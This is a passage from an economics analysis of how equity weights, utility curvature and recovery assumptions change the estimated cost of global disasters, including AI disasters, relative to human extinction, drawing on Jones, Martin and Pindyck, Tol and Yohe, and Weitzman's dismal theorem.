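Weighting also reduces the richest billion people's share of the total value of deaths from 60% to 18%. Even after weighting, though, a poor person's death counts for only half as much as a rich person's. With log utility, the US figure of 6 makes ε slightly greater than 1. The general formula, ε = η + 1/v, gives 1.17 for the rich group and 1.33 for the poor one. Those values are well inside the range the OECD found, so log utility fits the available evidence on income and the value of life reasonably well.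 If the value of life were exactly proportional to income, every year of life would be worth six years of consumption, and extinction would cost $468 trillion a year with or without weights.

The total also depends on the value assigned to an American life. Using the OECD's suggested $8.5 million instead of $10 million lowers v to about 5.3 and the world's utility to 27 billion units. Replacing the three groups with one representative person on $9,750 would raise the total to about 36.7 billion units, because it leaves out how much less utility the poorest people have.

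These figures cover only one year, but they are already large next to the $543.5 trillion that the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al.) puts on extinction as a whole. In plain dollars, losses in the three-group world would pass that amount in less than a year and a half. The Playbook's figure is low partly because one of the two estimates behind it values a whole life at $50,000, which is the value of about eleven weeks of a rich person's life in the table. A full valuation would also require choosing how many lost years to count and whether to include people who would have been born later. Both choices could easily matter more than the equity weights.

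### Where the scale breaks

Log utility is at the low end of the usual range for η. At η = 2, with the constant again chosen so that v = 6 at $40,000, utility is 7 − 40,000/c. A rich person has a utility of 6, a person in the middle group 2, and a poor person −13.

Negative utility means that a person would be better off dead. In this calculation, utility is negative for anyone living on less than $40,000/7, or about $5,700, a year. Three billion people in the illustrative world live on less than that. Each has a utility of −13, and together they outweigh everyone else's positive utility, so the world's total is −25 billion units. According to this calculation, human extinction would be an improvement worth about $59 trillion a year in weighted dollars.

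The problem starts below η = 2. At η = 1.4, the dividing line is about $1,900. A poor person with an income of $2,000 is just above it and has a utility of 0.21, so the formula counts the deaths of 28 poor people as equal to the death of one rich person. At η = 3, the line is above $11,000, so both the poor and middle groups are below it.

These results come from extending a US calibration to the whole world, and they aren't evidence about poor people's lives. People on $2,000 a year go to some trouble and expense to stay alive. The value of 6 is based on what Americans give up for safety. The parameter η describes how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and we can't infer from that the income at which life stops being worth living. Jones needed only the American end of the curve because everyone in his model has the same consumption. Applying the curve at a twentieth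 of that consumption is pure extrapolation.

The extrapolation also conflicts with the existing evidence. At η = 2, the formula gives an ε of 2.2 at American incomes and 4.5 for the middle group, compared with the OECD's range of 0.5 to 1.5. The middle group's v is only 0.4, which implies that people in it would not give up even half a year's consumption for a year of life. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v can hardly be below 1, because a person has to be alive to consume anything.

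### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to give every life the same value, regardless of income. Another is to calibrate the constant separately for each country, using local evidence on what people pay for safety. A third is to separate survival from income, so that η applies to lost consumption and a second parameter applies to deaths. The table shows versions of all three for the three-group world at η = 2. The middle column gives the utility of one year of life for a rich, middle-income and poor person, in that order.

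| Treatment at η = 2 | Utility of a life-year | Extinction, weighted, per year |
|---|---|---|
| US calibration for everyone | 6, 2, −13 | −$59 trillion |
| Equal value for each life, at six years of world-mean consumption | 24.6, 24.6, 24.6 | $468 trillion |
| Local calibration, with v = 6 everywhere (ε = 1) | 6, 30, 120 | $1,155 trillion |
| Local calibration, with v lower in poorer countries (ε = 1.5) | 6, 13.4, 26.8 | $333 trillion |
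| Separate parameters, with survival valued as under log utility | 24.6, 18.0, 12.3 | $318 trillion |

Equal value has the strongest political support. Britain and the United States already use it at home, and after 1995 it is hard to imagine governments agreeing on anything else for a global risk. But it implies strange trade-offs within each group once η is as high as 2. The rich would have to value a year of life at nearly 25 years of consumption, four times what Jones finds for Americans, and the poor at only 1.2 years.

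Local calibration respects people's own choices, so it is the right approach for the Congolese road. But it gives too much weight to deaths in poor countries when used to compare countries, with a poor person's death counting 20 times as much as a rich person's if ε is 1. It also doesn't settle which constant to use when incomes change. If AI growth raised a Tanzanian's income to $40,000 a year, she could keep her old constant and count for far more than an American with the same income, or switch to the American constant and appear to lose utility by getting richer. A collapse causes the opposite problem, because an American who kept the American constant after falling to $2,000 would have a utility of −13.

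Separate parameters avoid the negative numbers without forcing a choice of η. Anthoff and Emmerling similarly gave inequality between regions and inequality over time a parameter each. The drawback is that the resulting sum no longer describes any one person's preferences, so the planner has to set the survival parameter by an explicit ethical judgement. That seems acceptable for a global disaster, and valuing every life equally is the natural starting point. The planner still has to check that no one's loss of income counts for more than their death would, because at η = 2 it quite easily can.

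Whichever fix analysts choose, Bressler and Heal advise them to publish the number of deaths first and the money value second. Readers need to be able to substitute their own value because totals for the same eight billion deaths range from $318 trillion to $1,155 trillion.

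## How far weighting raises a disaster's cost relative to extinction

With deaths and lost income on one scale, a planner can compare a survivable disaster with extinction by dividing one loss by the other:

disaster-to-extinction ratio = welfare lost in the disaster / welfare lost in extinction

If the ratio is 5%, a planner who maximizes expected utility would work as hard to prevent a 20% chance of the disaster as a 1% chance of extinction.

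The reference income has no effect on this ratio, though it can change a weighted dollar total enormously. Converting utility into dollars divides both losses by the marginal utility of a dollar at the reference income, which cancels out of the ratio. Officials in Washington and Nairobi who each used their own country's income as the reference would report very different dollar costs but the same ratio.

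### Permanent losses without deaths

Patterns A, B and C each cost the illustrative three-group world a fifth of its consumption, or $15.6 trillion a year. If the loss lasts forever, nobody dies and incomes would otherwise have stayed the same, then every year is alike, and the ratio of a pattern's loss to the loss from extinction is the same for one year as for all years together, at any discount rate. The loss from extinction is $398.5 trillion a year in plain dollars, or 32.6 billion units a year in log utility. The table starts with each pattern's loss as a share of the loss from extinction in plain dollars, then multiplies it by three factors to get the share in log utility.

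| Pattern | Share of extinction, plain dollars | Weights on who loses | Extra harm of large losses | Extinction's lower weighted total | Share of extinction, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (equal shares) | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 5.5% |
| B (poor lose most) | 3.9% | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 8.7% |
| C (rich lose most) | 3.9% | 0.56 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 3.0% |

Log utility makes pattern B 2.2 times as costly relative to extinction as it is in plain dollars, but unequal damage explains only part of that. The 2.2 is the product of three factors. The first, 1.46, is the weighting ratio with weights fixed at incomes before the disaster. The second, 1.21, arises because each further dollar a person loses hurts more than the one before. The third, 1.25, would apply to any disaster, because weighting lowers the cost of extinction to $318 trillion a year and so makes any given loss a larger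 fraction of it.

That last factor is the least secure, because it depends on poor people valuing a year of life at fewer years of consumption than rich people do. If everyone valued it at six years of consumption, pattern B would cost 3.3% as much as extinction in plain dollars and 5.9% as much with log utility. Using the OECD's $8.5 million for an American life instead of $10 million would raise the log-utility figure from 8.7% to about 10%.

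Much deeper losses can bring a disaster's cost close to that of extinction even without inequality. If everyone permanently lost 90% of their consumption, the cost would be 18% of extinction's in plain dollars and 57% with log utility. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and survival in a drastically and irreversibly worse state as existential risks. A loss this deep fits the second description, and in practice it would also kill many people.

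### Adding deaths

A person in the poor group loses 3.00 log units a year by dying, compared with 0.51 by losing 40% of their consumption. If pattern B also kills 5% of the poor group, or 150 million people, and the population never makes up the difference, the weighted ratio rises from 8.7% to 9.8%. The ratio in plain dollars rises only from 3.9% to 4.1%, because the plain value of a poor person's life is so low. Giving every life the world's average value in log units would raise the weighted ratio to 10.3%.

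Deaths would outweigh the lost income in pattern B only if about 27% of the poor group died, some 800 million people. If the deaths fell evenly on all three groups, the threshold would be 8% of the world's population, because under log utility the average life counts for more than a poor person's. The famine projected for a nuclear war that produces 27 million tonnes of soot would be far above that threshold, leaving about a fifth of humanity without food, while the food-price shock after the invasion of Ukraine was far below it.

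Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, make the same comparison for a world where everyone has the same income. They set the value of a life at seven times lifetime consumption, the average of estimates that range from three to ten. At η = 2, a catastrophe that kills 5% of people is then as bad as a permanent 26% cut in everyone's consumption. In the three-group world with log utility, the equivalent cut is 18%, mainly because the lives of people with low incomes count for less in the calculation.

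Martin and Pindyck's main example is the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on output or survivors' consumption. A valuation based on lost income would miss almost all of the harm. They also expect people would pay much more to avoid certain death than the value of a statistical life implies. If so, all the ratios given here for non-fatal losses are too high.

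### How long the loss lasts

Few disasters last forever. At a discount rate of 2%, a loss counts about 2% less for each year it lies in the future, so the next ten years carry 18% of the weight of all future time. If a slump follows pattern B for ten years and then ends completely, the loss is therefore 18% of 8.7%, or about 1.6%, of the loss from extinction. The table shows other durations and discount rates, with log utility throughout.

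| Duration of pattern B | 2% discount rate | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 0.42% | 0.09% |
| 50 years | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0.42% |
| Permanent | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

A planner who thinks that people's welfare matters equally whenever they live would discount future welfare at a rate close to zero. As the rate falls towards zero, the cost of extinction keeps growing because the lost lives of more future generations count, while a ten-year slump harms only the people who live through it. The slump's cost therefore shrinks towards nothing as a share of extinction's, and no plausible equity weight can offset this. A permanent loss keeps its share because it makes every later generation poorer.

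Economic growth slowly lowers even the permanent ratio. With log utility, if everyone in the three-group world became ten times richer, extinction would cause a larger welfare loss per year, but losing a given percentage of consumption would cause the same loss as before. The loss from Pattern B would therefore fall from 8.7% of the loss from extinction to 5.5%.

Countries recover only partly from some disasters. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, studied consumer spending in 24 countries over more than a century. They estimated that the average disaster lasted about six years and cut consumption by about 30%, and that roughly half of that drop later reversed. Suppose that half of each group's percentage loss in pattern B likewise becomes permanent after ten years. At a 2% discount rate, the disaster then costs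 4.8% as much as extinction, compared with 1.6% if recovery is complete, and two thirds of the 4.8% comes after the first ten years. At a 0.1% rate, it still costs 3.9% as much as extinction, while a slump with complete recovery costs almost nothing by comparison.

### Evidence on recovery

Most of the disasters that Nakamura and colleagues identify happened during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and their sample contains almost no very poor countries. Cerra and Saxena used a broader sample in *Growth Dynamics* (2008) and found less recovery. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), they put the lasting losses at 5% of output after a balance of payments crisis, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% after both together. With newer data, they found that all types of recession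 leave permanent losses.

Newer studies of war also find little recovery, although they disagree about the size of the loss. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, found that ten years after a conflict began, output in the countries that took part was 16% lower than in countries that stayed at peace, and the gap was still growing. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, put the loss at about 7% within five years, roughly half of Benmelech and Monteiro's estimate over the same period. They also found that output did not recover where fighting resumed after it had stopped, and that even lasting peace restored only a modest part of the lost output. People returned to work, but firms rebuilt little of their lost capital.

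Recovery may also be harder for poorer countries. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, investment fell steeply in low-income countries at war and only slightly in high-income ones, probably because firms in poorer countries found it harder to borrow. A disaster that began as pattern A could therefore become more like pattern B as richer countries rebuilt. Something similar happened inside the former Yugoslavia, according to the Regional Studies Association's *Ethnic conflict, civil war and regional growth in former Yugoslavia* (2026). Output per person in the affected regions was on average 38% lower than it would probably have been without the war, with no clear sign of long-run recovery by 2015. Losses tended to be more temporary in north-western regions, which were closer to Western European markets, than in the south-east.

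All these countries had a functioning world economy around them, and a global disaster might not leave one. Economists also call a loss permanent if output has not returned to its earlier trend after a decade or two. That evidence is useful to a planner with a 2% discount rate but of little use to one who cares as much about the year 3000 as about today.

Evidence about the collapse of whole societies covers longer periods but is much cruder. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates to trace 154 population declines over 30,000 years, with a median length of 98 years. Most ended with the population still below its starting level, though in 40% it regained at least 90% of that level. Populations that had been through frequent declines recovered better. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn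 (2024) takes this as a reason to fear that modern civilisation might recover slowly, because it has little experience of such declines.

Jehn roughly estimates that going from a pre-industrial society to an industrial one takes about 500 years, and that starting again from hunting and gathering would take about 5,000. Both figures assume that the process succeeds. The industrial revolution arguably began only once, and much of the easily accessible coal is gone, although survivors would find plenty of refined metal in the ruins. At a 2% discount rate, 500 years of poverty count almost as much as permanent poverty, but without discounting they are 0.05% of a million-year human future.

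Immediate extinction looks unlikely even after enormous losses of life. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers a catastrophe that kills half of humanity without wrecking infrastructure or the climate, and judges it exceedingly unlikely that extinction would follow within about a generation. The greater danger for the far future is that survivors never rebuild. A planner with a 0.1% discount rate would count a 10% chance that pattern B never ends as 0.9% as bad as extinction, and ten times as bad as a slump that is sure to happen but ends after ten years.

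The essay *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* expresses that danger as a fraction of the loss from extinction. It assumes that almost all the value of the future depends on humanity settling other star systems. The loss from a collapse is then how much it lowers the chance of getting there. In one set of estimates, the chance is 52% today and 23% after a fall to pre-industrial technology. Such a collapse removes 29 of the 52 percentage points, a loss 56% as large as extinction's. More optimistic guesses about rebuilding lower the figure to 17%, or to 2% if society falls only to an early industrial level.

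These inputs are guesses, as the essay states, and many people will find the assumption about other stars a strange basis for policy. Equity weights are also irrelevant to the result, because it doesn't depend directly on who loses income. But the essay shows how a disaster can be nearly as bad as extinction for reasons unrelated to the survivors' living standards. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves observes that people who study existential risk worry at least as much about such outcomes as about extinction.

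The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is greater than the difference between nobody dying and 99% dying. A sum over people alive today can't produce that result, because each death adds about the same amount. The model Jones uses can't produce it either. He notes that it treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, although many people feel that the second is worse. Anyone who agrees with Parfit should regard a ratio based only on present people as an upper limit for a disaster from which humanity is sure to recover.

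### When surviving counts as worse than dying

With η = 2, the comparison with extinction can fail badly. Calibrating the utility function to American incomes gives poor people's lives a negative value, so a planner has to value survival in some other way. One option is to assign everyone the rich person's figure of 6 units of utility a year. Extinction then reduces utility by 48 billion units a year. Pattern B, in which nobody dies, reduces it by 46.8 billion units a year if the loss is permanent, which is 98% of the loss from extinction.

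The poor group accounts for 40 billion of those units. Each person's consumption falls from $2,000 a year to $1,200, which counts as a loss of 13.3 units, more than twice the 6 units for losing their life. The loss already counts as much as a death once consumption has fallen by only 23%, to about $1,540 a year, which is more than a great many people live on today.

At η = 2, a dollar brings someone on $2,000 a year 400 times as much utility as it brings someone on $40,000. If a year of life counts as 6 units for everyone, it is therefore worth $240,000 to the richer person but only $600 to the poorer one. In pattern B the poorer person loses $800, so the calculation values a year of their life at less than the income they lose, even before it allows for the extra harm of large losses.

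This breaks the rule that a person should not lose more by surviving on less than by dying, unless the life left to them is worse than none. Someone may suffer so much that death would be no worse, but a planner who makes that judgement should be willing to make it about people who already live that way. The judgement has to be based on the person's suffering, not on a value of η chosen to describe the worth of an extra dollar.

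Martin and Pindyck met the same problem with a single income level. At η = 2, losing 75% of consumption lowers utility three times as much as death does if death is counted only as losing the benefit of being alive, yet most people would much rather be poor than dead. They therefore base the loss from death on what people pay for safety. At η = 2, this makes death as bad as losing 88% of consumption, which fixes the example. The problem returns at higher η because only the loss from death has a ceiling. At η = 3, their formula puts the equivalent loss at 74% (the paper prints 73%), so losing 75% is again worse than dying. At η = 4, everyone losing 80% of their consumption would be about six times as bad as everyone dying.

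The next table applies the rule to pattern B under several ways of valuing survival at η = 2. The last column divides a poor person's loss of income by the loss from their own death, so any figure above 1 breaks the rule.

| Value of a year of life at η = 2 | Pattern B as a share of extinction | Poor person's income loss / loss from death |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units for everyone | 98% | 2.2 |
| Equal value, at six years of world-mean consumption | 24% | 0.54 |
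| Local calibration, six years of own consumption | 10% | 0.11 |
| Local calibration, fewer years in poorer countries (ε = 1.5) | 33% | 0.50 |
| Separate parameters, with survival valued as under log utility | 35% | 1.08 |

The disaster and η are the same in every row, so the whole range from 10% to 98% comes from changing the value of survival. Separate parameters fail the test only narrowly, and raising the value of every life by a tenth would make them pass. Capping each person's loss at the value of their life would lower the 98% to 52%, but it is a bad substitute for choosing a sensible value, because a poor person who lost a quarter of their consumption would still count the same as one who had died.

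Such results are much harder to produce at lower values of η. At η = 1.4, pattern B costs 10% of extinction if every life has the equal value in the table, and 14% with separate parameters, so neither breaks the rule. With log utility and the American calibration, the consumption level that counts as death is about $99 a year, far below any level in pattern B. A large enough loss would still push consumption below $99. For any η of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no fixed value of life can satisfy the rule for every possible loss.

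## When a poor region collapses: weighted losses without limit

Suppose a disaster takes the same dollar amount from everyone in the illustrative three-group world. If it costs $15.6 trillion in a year, each person loses $1,950, and the poorest 3 billion people are left with $50 each. With log utility and world-mean consumption as the reference, the weighted loss is $119 trillion. If the disaster costs $15.9 trillion, the poorest people have $12.50 left and the weighted loss is $160 trillion, so a 2% increase in the dollar loss raises the weighted loss by a third. At $16 trillion, they have nothing left and the weighted loss is infinite.

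Hardly anyone could survive a year on $50, so the infinity comes more from a flaw in the formula than from the disaster itself. The flaw is harder to spot in an average over thousands of simulated futures than in a single example. A few futures in which a poor region's income approaches zero can determine that average.

### A climate model in which regions can collapse

Richard Tol found this problem in 2003 using the climate model FUND. In a few of its simulated futures, climate damage made some region's economy shrink. When he added up the damage with equity weights, the harm from one more tonne of carbon seemed to have an infinite variance, even though total damage was finite. Cost-benefit analysis requires a finite variance. Gary Yohe replied that governments can do more than cut emissions, and that aid could keep the poorest regions' economies from shrinking.

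The two economists then tested that reply together. Tol and Yohe (2007), in *Infinite uncertainty, forgotten feedbacks, and cost-benefit analysis of climate policy*, calculate the harm from an extra tonne as

marginal damage = Σ R × d × (world income / regional income)^η

Here d is the damage that the tonne does in one region in one year, incomes are per person in that same year, and the sum runs over all regions and years. R is the region's discount factor, which converts future damage into its value today:

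R = Π 1 / (1 + ρ + η × (g − f + h))

The product runs over every year up to the one being valued. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is how much less welfare counts merely because it comes later. The inner brackets contain the region's growth, where g is the growth it would achieve without climate damage or aid, f is the growth that climate damage takes away, and h is the growth that aid adds.

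As a region's income approaches zero, its equity weight grows without limit. Negative growth also makes the discount rate negative if ρ is small, so future damage counts for more than the same damage today. With ρ at zero and η = 1, a dollar lost in 50 years counts as 37 cents if the region grows by 2% a year, and as $4.59 if it shrinks by 3% a year.

Tol and Yohe ran a 16-region version of FUND 50,000 times with η at 1, drawing new values for the model's uncertain inputs each time. In the runs with aid, rich countries start paying as soon as income per person falls in any region outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The transfers exactly offset the fall, up to a limit of 1% or 2% of OECD income. The table gives the results in dollars per tonne of carbon, with ρ at zero.

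| Limit on aid | Median, unweighted | Median, weighted | Mean, unweighted | Mean, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 56 | 112 | 227 | 12,523 |
| 1% of OECD income | 53 | 100 | 95 | 193 |
| 2% of OECD income | 53 | 100 | 130 | 255 |

Without aid, the weights double the median but multiply the mean by 55. The weighted mean exceeds the result in at least 95% of runs, and the published percentiles imply that the worst 5% of runs account for at least 58% of that mean. Aid of up to 2% of OECD income cuts the weighted mean by 98% but barely changes the median.

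The standard deviation was just as unstable. With ρ at 1% and no aid, it jumped when a single run, shortly before the 40,000th, produced enormous damage in one region. Aid capped at 2% removed that jump. A higher discount rate also helps, because most collapses lie far in the future. With ρ at 3%, weights raise the mean only from $1.30 to $8.90, even without aid.

### Counting a collapse twice

The unweighted results already use a separate discount rate for each region, so the difference between $227 and $12,523 comes from the equity weights alone. But the way the formula combines weights with discounting probably makes that difference too large.

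With ρ at zero and η = 1, the discount factor R equals the region's income today divided by its future income. The weight also divides by that future income. Suppose a region's income starts at $2,000 per person and shrinks by 3% a year for 50 years, to $436, while the world average stays at $9,750. The discount factor is 4.59 and the weight is 22.4, so together they multiply a dollar of damage by 103. Under log utility, the multiplier should be only 22.4, because the weight already accounts for how poor the people have become.

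Anthoff and colleagues call this combination incorrect in an earlier paper of Tol's. They say a planner who converts damage into world-average dollars should discount at the world-average rate. They don't discuss Tol and Yohe's study, but its formula has the same form. In Anthoff and colleagues' scenario of rapid growth, the mistake roughly halved the result because poor regions were growing faster than the world as a whole, but in a collapse it exaggerates the loss.

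The correct weights would multiply each region's unweighted damage by a constant equal to today's world income divided by the region's income today. For sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region in FUND, that constant is about 15. Correct weights therefore could not raise the mean 55-fold unless gains elsewhere cancelled much of the damage. They also wouldn't stabilise the mean. Even the unweighted mean is four times the median, because a negative discount rate makes late damage in a shrinking region count for so much. The problem comes from the rising value of a dollar to people who are losing nearly everything, and equity weights make it worse.

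### What carries over to AI disasters

Tol and Yohe modelled only climate damage, so applying their result to AI is an argument by analogy. A simulation of AI disasters might include thousands of slumps, blackouts and wars, a handful of which leave some poor region destitute. The weighted average loss might then depend mostly on that handful, and reporting only the average would hide this.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the harm from one more tonne of carbon depends on what one more dollar is worth after the collapse, while the harm from an AI disaster that causes the collapse is the total fall in utility. The table shows both quantities for a person in the illustrative world who normally lives on $2,000 a year. Losses are in world-average dollars.

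| Consumption left | Weight on one more dollar, η = 1 | Total loss, η = 1 | Total loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $6,800 | $47,500 |
| $200 | 49 | $22,400 | $428,000 |
| $20 | 488 | $44,900 | $4.7 million |
| $2 | 4,875 | $67,400 | $47.5 million |

At η = 1, each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the weight by ten but adds the same $22,400 to the total loss. At η = 2, each tenfold fall multiplies the total loss by about ten. A 1% chance of being left on $20 is therefore about as bad as certainly losing half one's consumption at η = 2, but only a fifteenth as bad at η = 1. Rare cases of destitution are much less likely to dominate the valuation of an AI disaster if the analyst uses log utility and calculates full changes in utility.

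It also matters whether a model expresses damage as a percentage of what people have or as a fixed number of dollars. A percentage loss below 100% always leaves people with something, but a fixed dollar loss, as in the example that opened this section, can leave the poorest with nothing. An analyst should check whether a model allows this before interpreting any average.

### Whether donors could pay

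In Tol and Yohe's simulations, aid is cheap because collapses are rare, confined to particular regions and far from the donors. Aid changes American income in 2100 in only about 1% of runs and never lowers it by more than 10%, but it can raise income in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 60%. The 2% limit on aid also cuts the weighted 95th percentile from $11,464 to $968, which implies that more regions collapse after 2100.

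An AI disaster that hits a poor region could also hit donors in the same year. If 300 million of the poorest people in the illustrative world fell to $200 a year, restoring them to $2,000 would cost $540 billion, or 1.35% of the rich group's normal consumption. If the rich had also lost 30% of their consumption, as in pattern C, the cost would still be only 1.9% of what remained. The rich could afford that, but it is well above the 0.7% of income that OECD countries aim to give in aid, a target few of them reach.

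If all 3 billion poor people fell to $200, a full rescue would cost $5.4 trillion, or 19% of what the rich had left. If the rich gave only 2%, each poor person would get $187. This would nearly double their consumption and, because the first dollars are worth the most, remove 29% of their weighted loss at η = 1 and 54% at η = 2.

The money could still buy food after a financial crash. After a nuclear war or a long power outage there might be none to buy, and a payment from Germany would do little for a town in Niger with no grain for sale. Food stocks and working radios put in place beforehand would be more dependable than a promise of cash. An estimate of the damage should subtract only aid that is likely to arrive.

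Too little aid can make the damage estimates more variable. With ρ at zero, aid limited to 1% of OECD income raises the standard deviation of unweighted damage from $3,002 to $8,297. Tol and Yohe explain that a collapsed economy has little left to damage, while one that aid barely keeps going can still suffer large losses. The aid kept people's livelihoods from disappearing, but an analyst who saw only these figures might conclude that it had increased the danger.

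### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar infinite result without assuming any poor regions. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), he asks how much a society would give up today for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which is high if the society might be very poor by then.

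If future growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the amount society would pay for the extra unit is finite. But nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from limited data, and allowing for errors in the estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely. The probability of a terrible outcome then falls only as a power of its size (a "fat tail"), while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. For large enough losses, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so there is no limit to what society would pay for the extra unit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It holds for any constant η above zero and any finite amount of data.

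He used climate change as his main example, but his short list of comparable nightmares also included "runaway computer systems", pandemics and asteroids. He suspected that climate change was the most serious of them, but admitted that this was perhaps only an intuition.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption is too low to describe human life. At e^−20 of present consumption, someone who now spends $40,000 a year would spend less than a hundredth of a cent. With log utility, the expected loss of utility in Weitzman's bell-curve example is finite once there are at least two observations, even though the expected value of one more dollar is infinite. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for estimates of marginal harm than for comparisons between AI disasters.

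Nordhaus (2010) likewise argues that the theorem applies only "under limited conditions". Other critics note that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean society should save everything. Once it has set aside a reasonable amount for the future, nobody can be left with nothing, and the value of saving more is finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this works only if the savings are sure to survive the disaster. If a policy only improves the odds, the value can again be infinite. The reply seems right for most spending on AI safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster but doesn't guarantee anyone an income afterwards, though stored food comes closer to a guarantee.

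Millner also finds that the result depends heavily on η. If damage rises with the square of warming, and the probability of extreme warming falls with its square, expected welfare is finite only when η is below 1.5. With the much steeper damage that Weitzman later assumed, the limit is about 1.15. Any chance of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely bad when η is 1 or more. But people would die long before consumption reached zero, and Millner considers it absurd to model this collapse as though the population stayed the same.

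Whether the problem arises in practice depends on the climate model. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three models 100,000 times each and estimated how fast the probability of extreme results declines. The tail index, which measures this, is below 2 if the variance is infinite and below 1 if there is no meaningful mean either. DICE and PAGE passed easily, but FUND failed at low discount rates.

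With ρ at 1% and η = 1, FUND's tail index is 1.00 without equity weights and 0.62 with them, according to one standard estimator. But across all their settings, Anthoff and Tol judge that the weights have little effect, and the weights sometimes make extreme results less likely. The structure of the model matters more. In DICE, damage is a fraction of consumption and can't use it all up. In FUND, damage is an amount that can exceed income. PAGE also subtracts an amount, but its uncertain inputs have upper and lower limits.

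### Floors, caps and other remedies

To compare the remedies, suppose a disaster strikes the illustrative world. A person who lived on $2,000 before it now has a 99% chance of being left with $1,200 and a 1% chance of being left with $20. The table shows the value of one year of losses at η = 2, in world-average dollars.

| Treatment | Loss if left with $20 | Mean loss | Share of the mean from the 1% case |
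|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $4.7 million | $78,400 | 60% |
| Consumption never counted below $100 | $903,000 | $40,400 | 22% |
| Consumption never counted below $200 | $428,000 | $35,600 | 12% |
| Utility function with a lower limit | $405,000 | $29,500 | 14% |
| Loss capped at the value of a year of life | $58,500 | $32,000 | 2% |
| Aid that restores consumption to $1,200 | $31,700 | $31,700 | 1% |

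With log utility and no limit, the 1% case would supply only 8% of the mean.

A subsistence floor is easy to apply, but its level is hard to justify. Weitzman derived one from the value of life. At η = 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + λ) of normal consumption, where λ is the value of life in years of consumption. He took λ to be about 100, which puts the floor at 1%, or $20 for this person, and leaves the first row of the table unchanged. He was comparing the value of a whole life with one year's consumption. If we use the value of a single year of life instead, which is about six years of consumption for an American, the floor rises to a seventh, or $286. An extra dollar is worth about 10,000 times its normal value at the lower floor and 49 times at the higher one. This gap supports Weitzman's warning that such limits replace infinity with a number that depends on a poorly understood choice.

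At η = 2, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, although it has an upper limit as consumption grows. Adding a constant to everyone's consumption before calculating utility sets a lower limit. The table uses a constant of $200, which also slightly lowers the value of ordinary losses. Millner recommends utility functions of this type, but in his example the value of a sure future dollar varies by a factor of about 100 million as the constant goes from 0.4% to 400% of present consumption. He also shows that the total loss for society can be infinite if a few people are extremely averse to risk, even when each person's loss has a limit.

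The cap at the value of a year of life is the best default for an AI disaster. It follows from the rule that surviving on less should not count as worse than dying, and it counts someone left with $20 as dead, which they almost certainly would be. The table values a year of life at six years of world-mean consumption. Doubling that value would add only $585 to the mean loss, whereas lowering the floor from $200 to $100 adds nearly $4,800. The probability of destitution still has to be estimated, but the cap limits the effect of an error in it. Since everyone at the cap counts the same, the number of people there needs to appear next to the total.

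Aid differs from the other remedies because it changes what happens to people, so the estimate should include it only if someone is going to send it. Aid costs $1,180 for each person it rescues, but at η = 2 a rich donor's dollars get so little weight that the weighted cost is only about $70.

Reporting the median avoids the infinity without changing the utility function. In this example the median loss is $31,700, and it would stay there if the chance of being left with $20 rose from 1% to 49%, so a planner who cares about rare disasters can't rely on the median alone. Anthoff and Tol advise analysts to test whether a mean exists before giving it to policymakers, and to leave it out if it doesn't. For an AI disaster, a report could first give the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, with the number of people left destitute at each, and then a mean with the cap applied.

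## What priority to the worse off and concern for equality imply

The equity weights used so far give poor people's losses more weight only because a lost dollar does them more harm. A planner might also think that harm to badly off people matters more in itself, or that it is bad for some people to be much worse off than others. All three reasons increase the weight of pattern B, in which the poor lose 40% of their consumption and the rich lose 13%. They have different implications for extinction, after which there are no poor people and no inequality.

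### Three reasons and three formulas

A utilitarian adds up everyone's utility:

W = Σ u(c)

Here W is the welfare of the whole world.

A prioritarian also gives more weight to a unit of utility when the person who gains or loses it is badly off. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, use this formula:

W = Σ g(u(c) − u(z)), where g(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln x if γ = 1

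The parameter γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off receive, and γ = 0 gives utilitarianism. The formula measures each person's utility relative to z, the level of consumption at which utility is set to zero. Adler and colleagues use central values of γ = 1 and z = $500 a year, the latter informed by the World Bank's extreme poverty line. In the illustrative three-group world, a poor person is then 1.39 units of log utility above zero and a rich person 4.38, so an extra unit of utility counts 3.2 times as much for the poor person. An extra dollar counts 63 times as much for the poor person as for the rich person, compared with 20 times under utilitarianism.

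An egalitarian cares about the gaps between people. One simple formula is

W = average utility − λ × average gap in utility between two people

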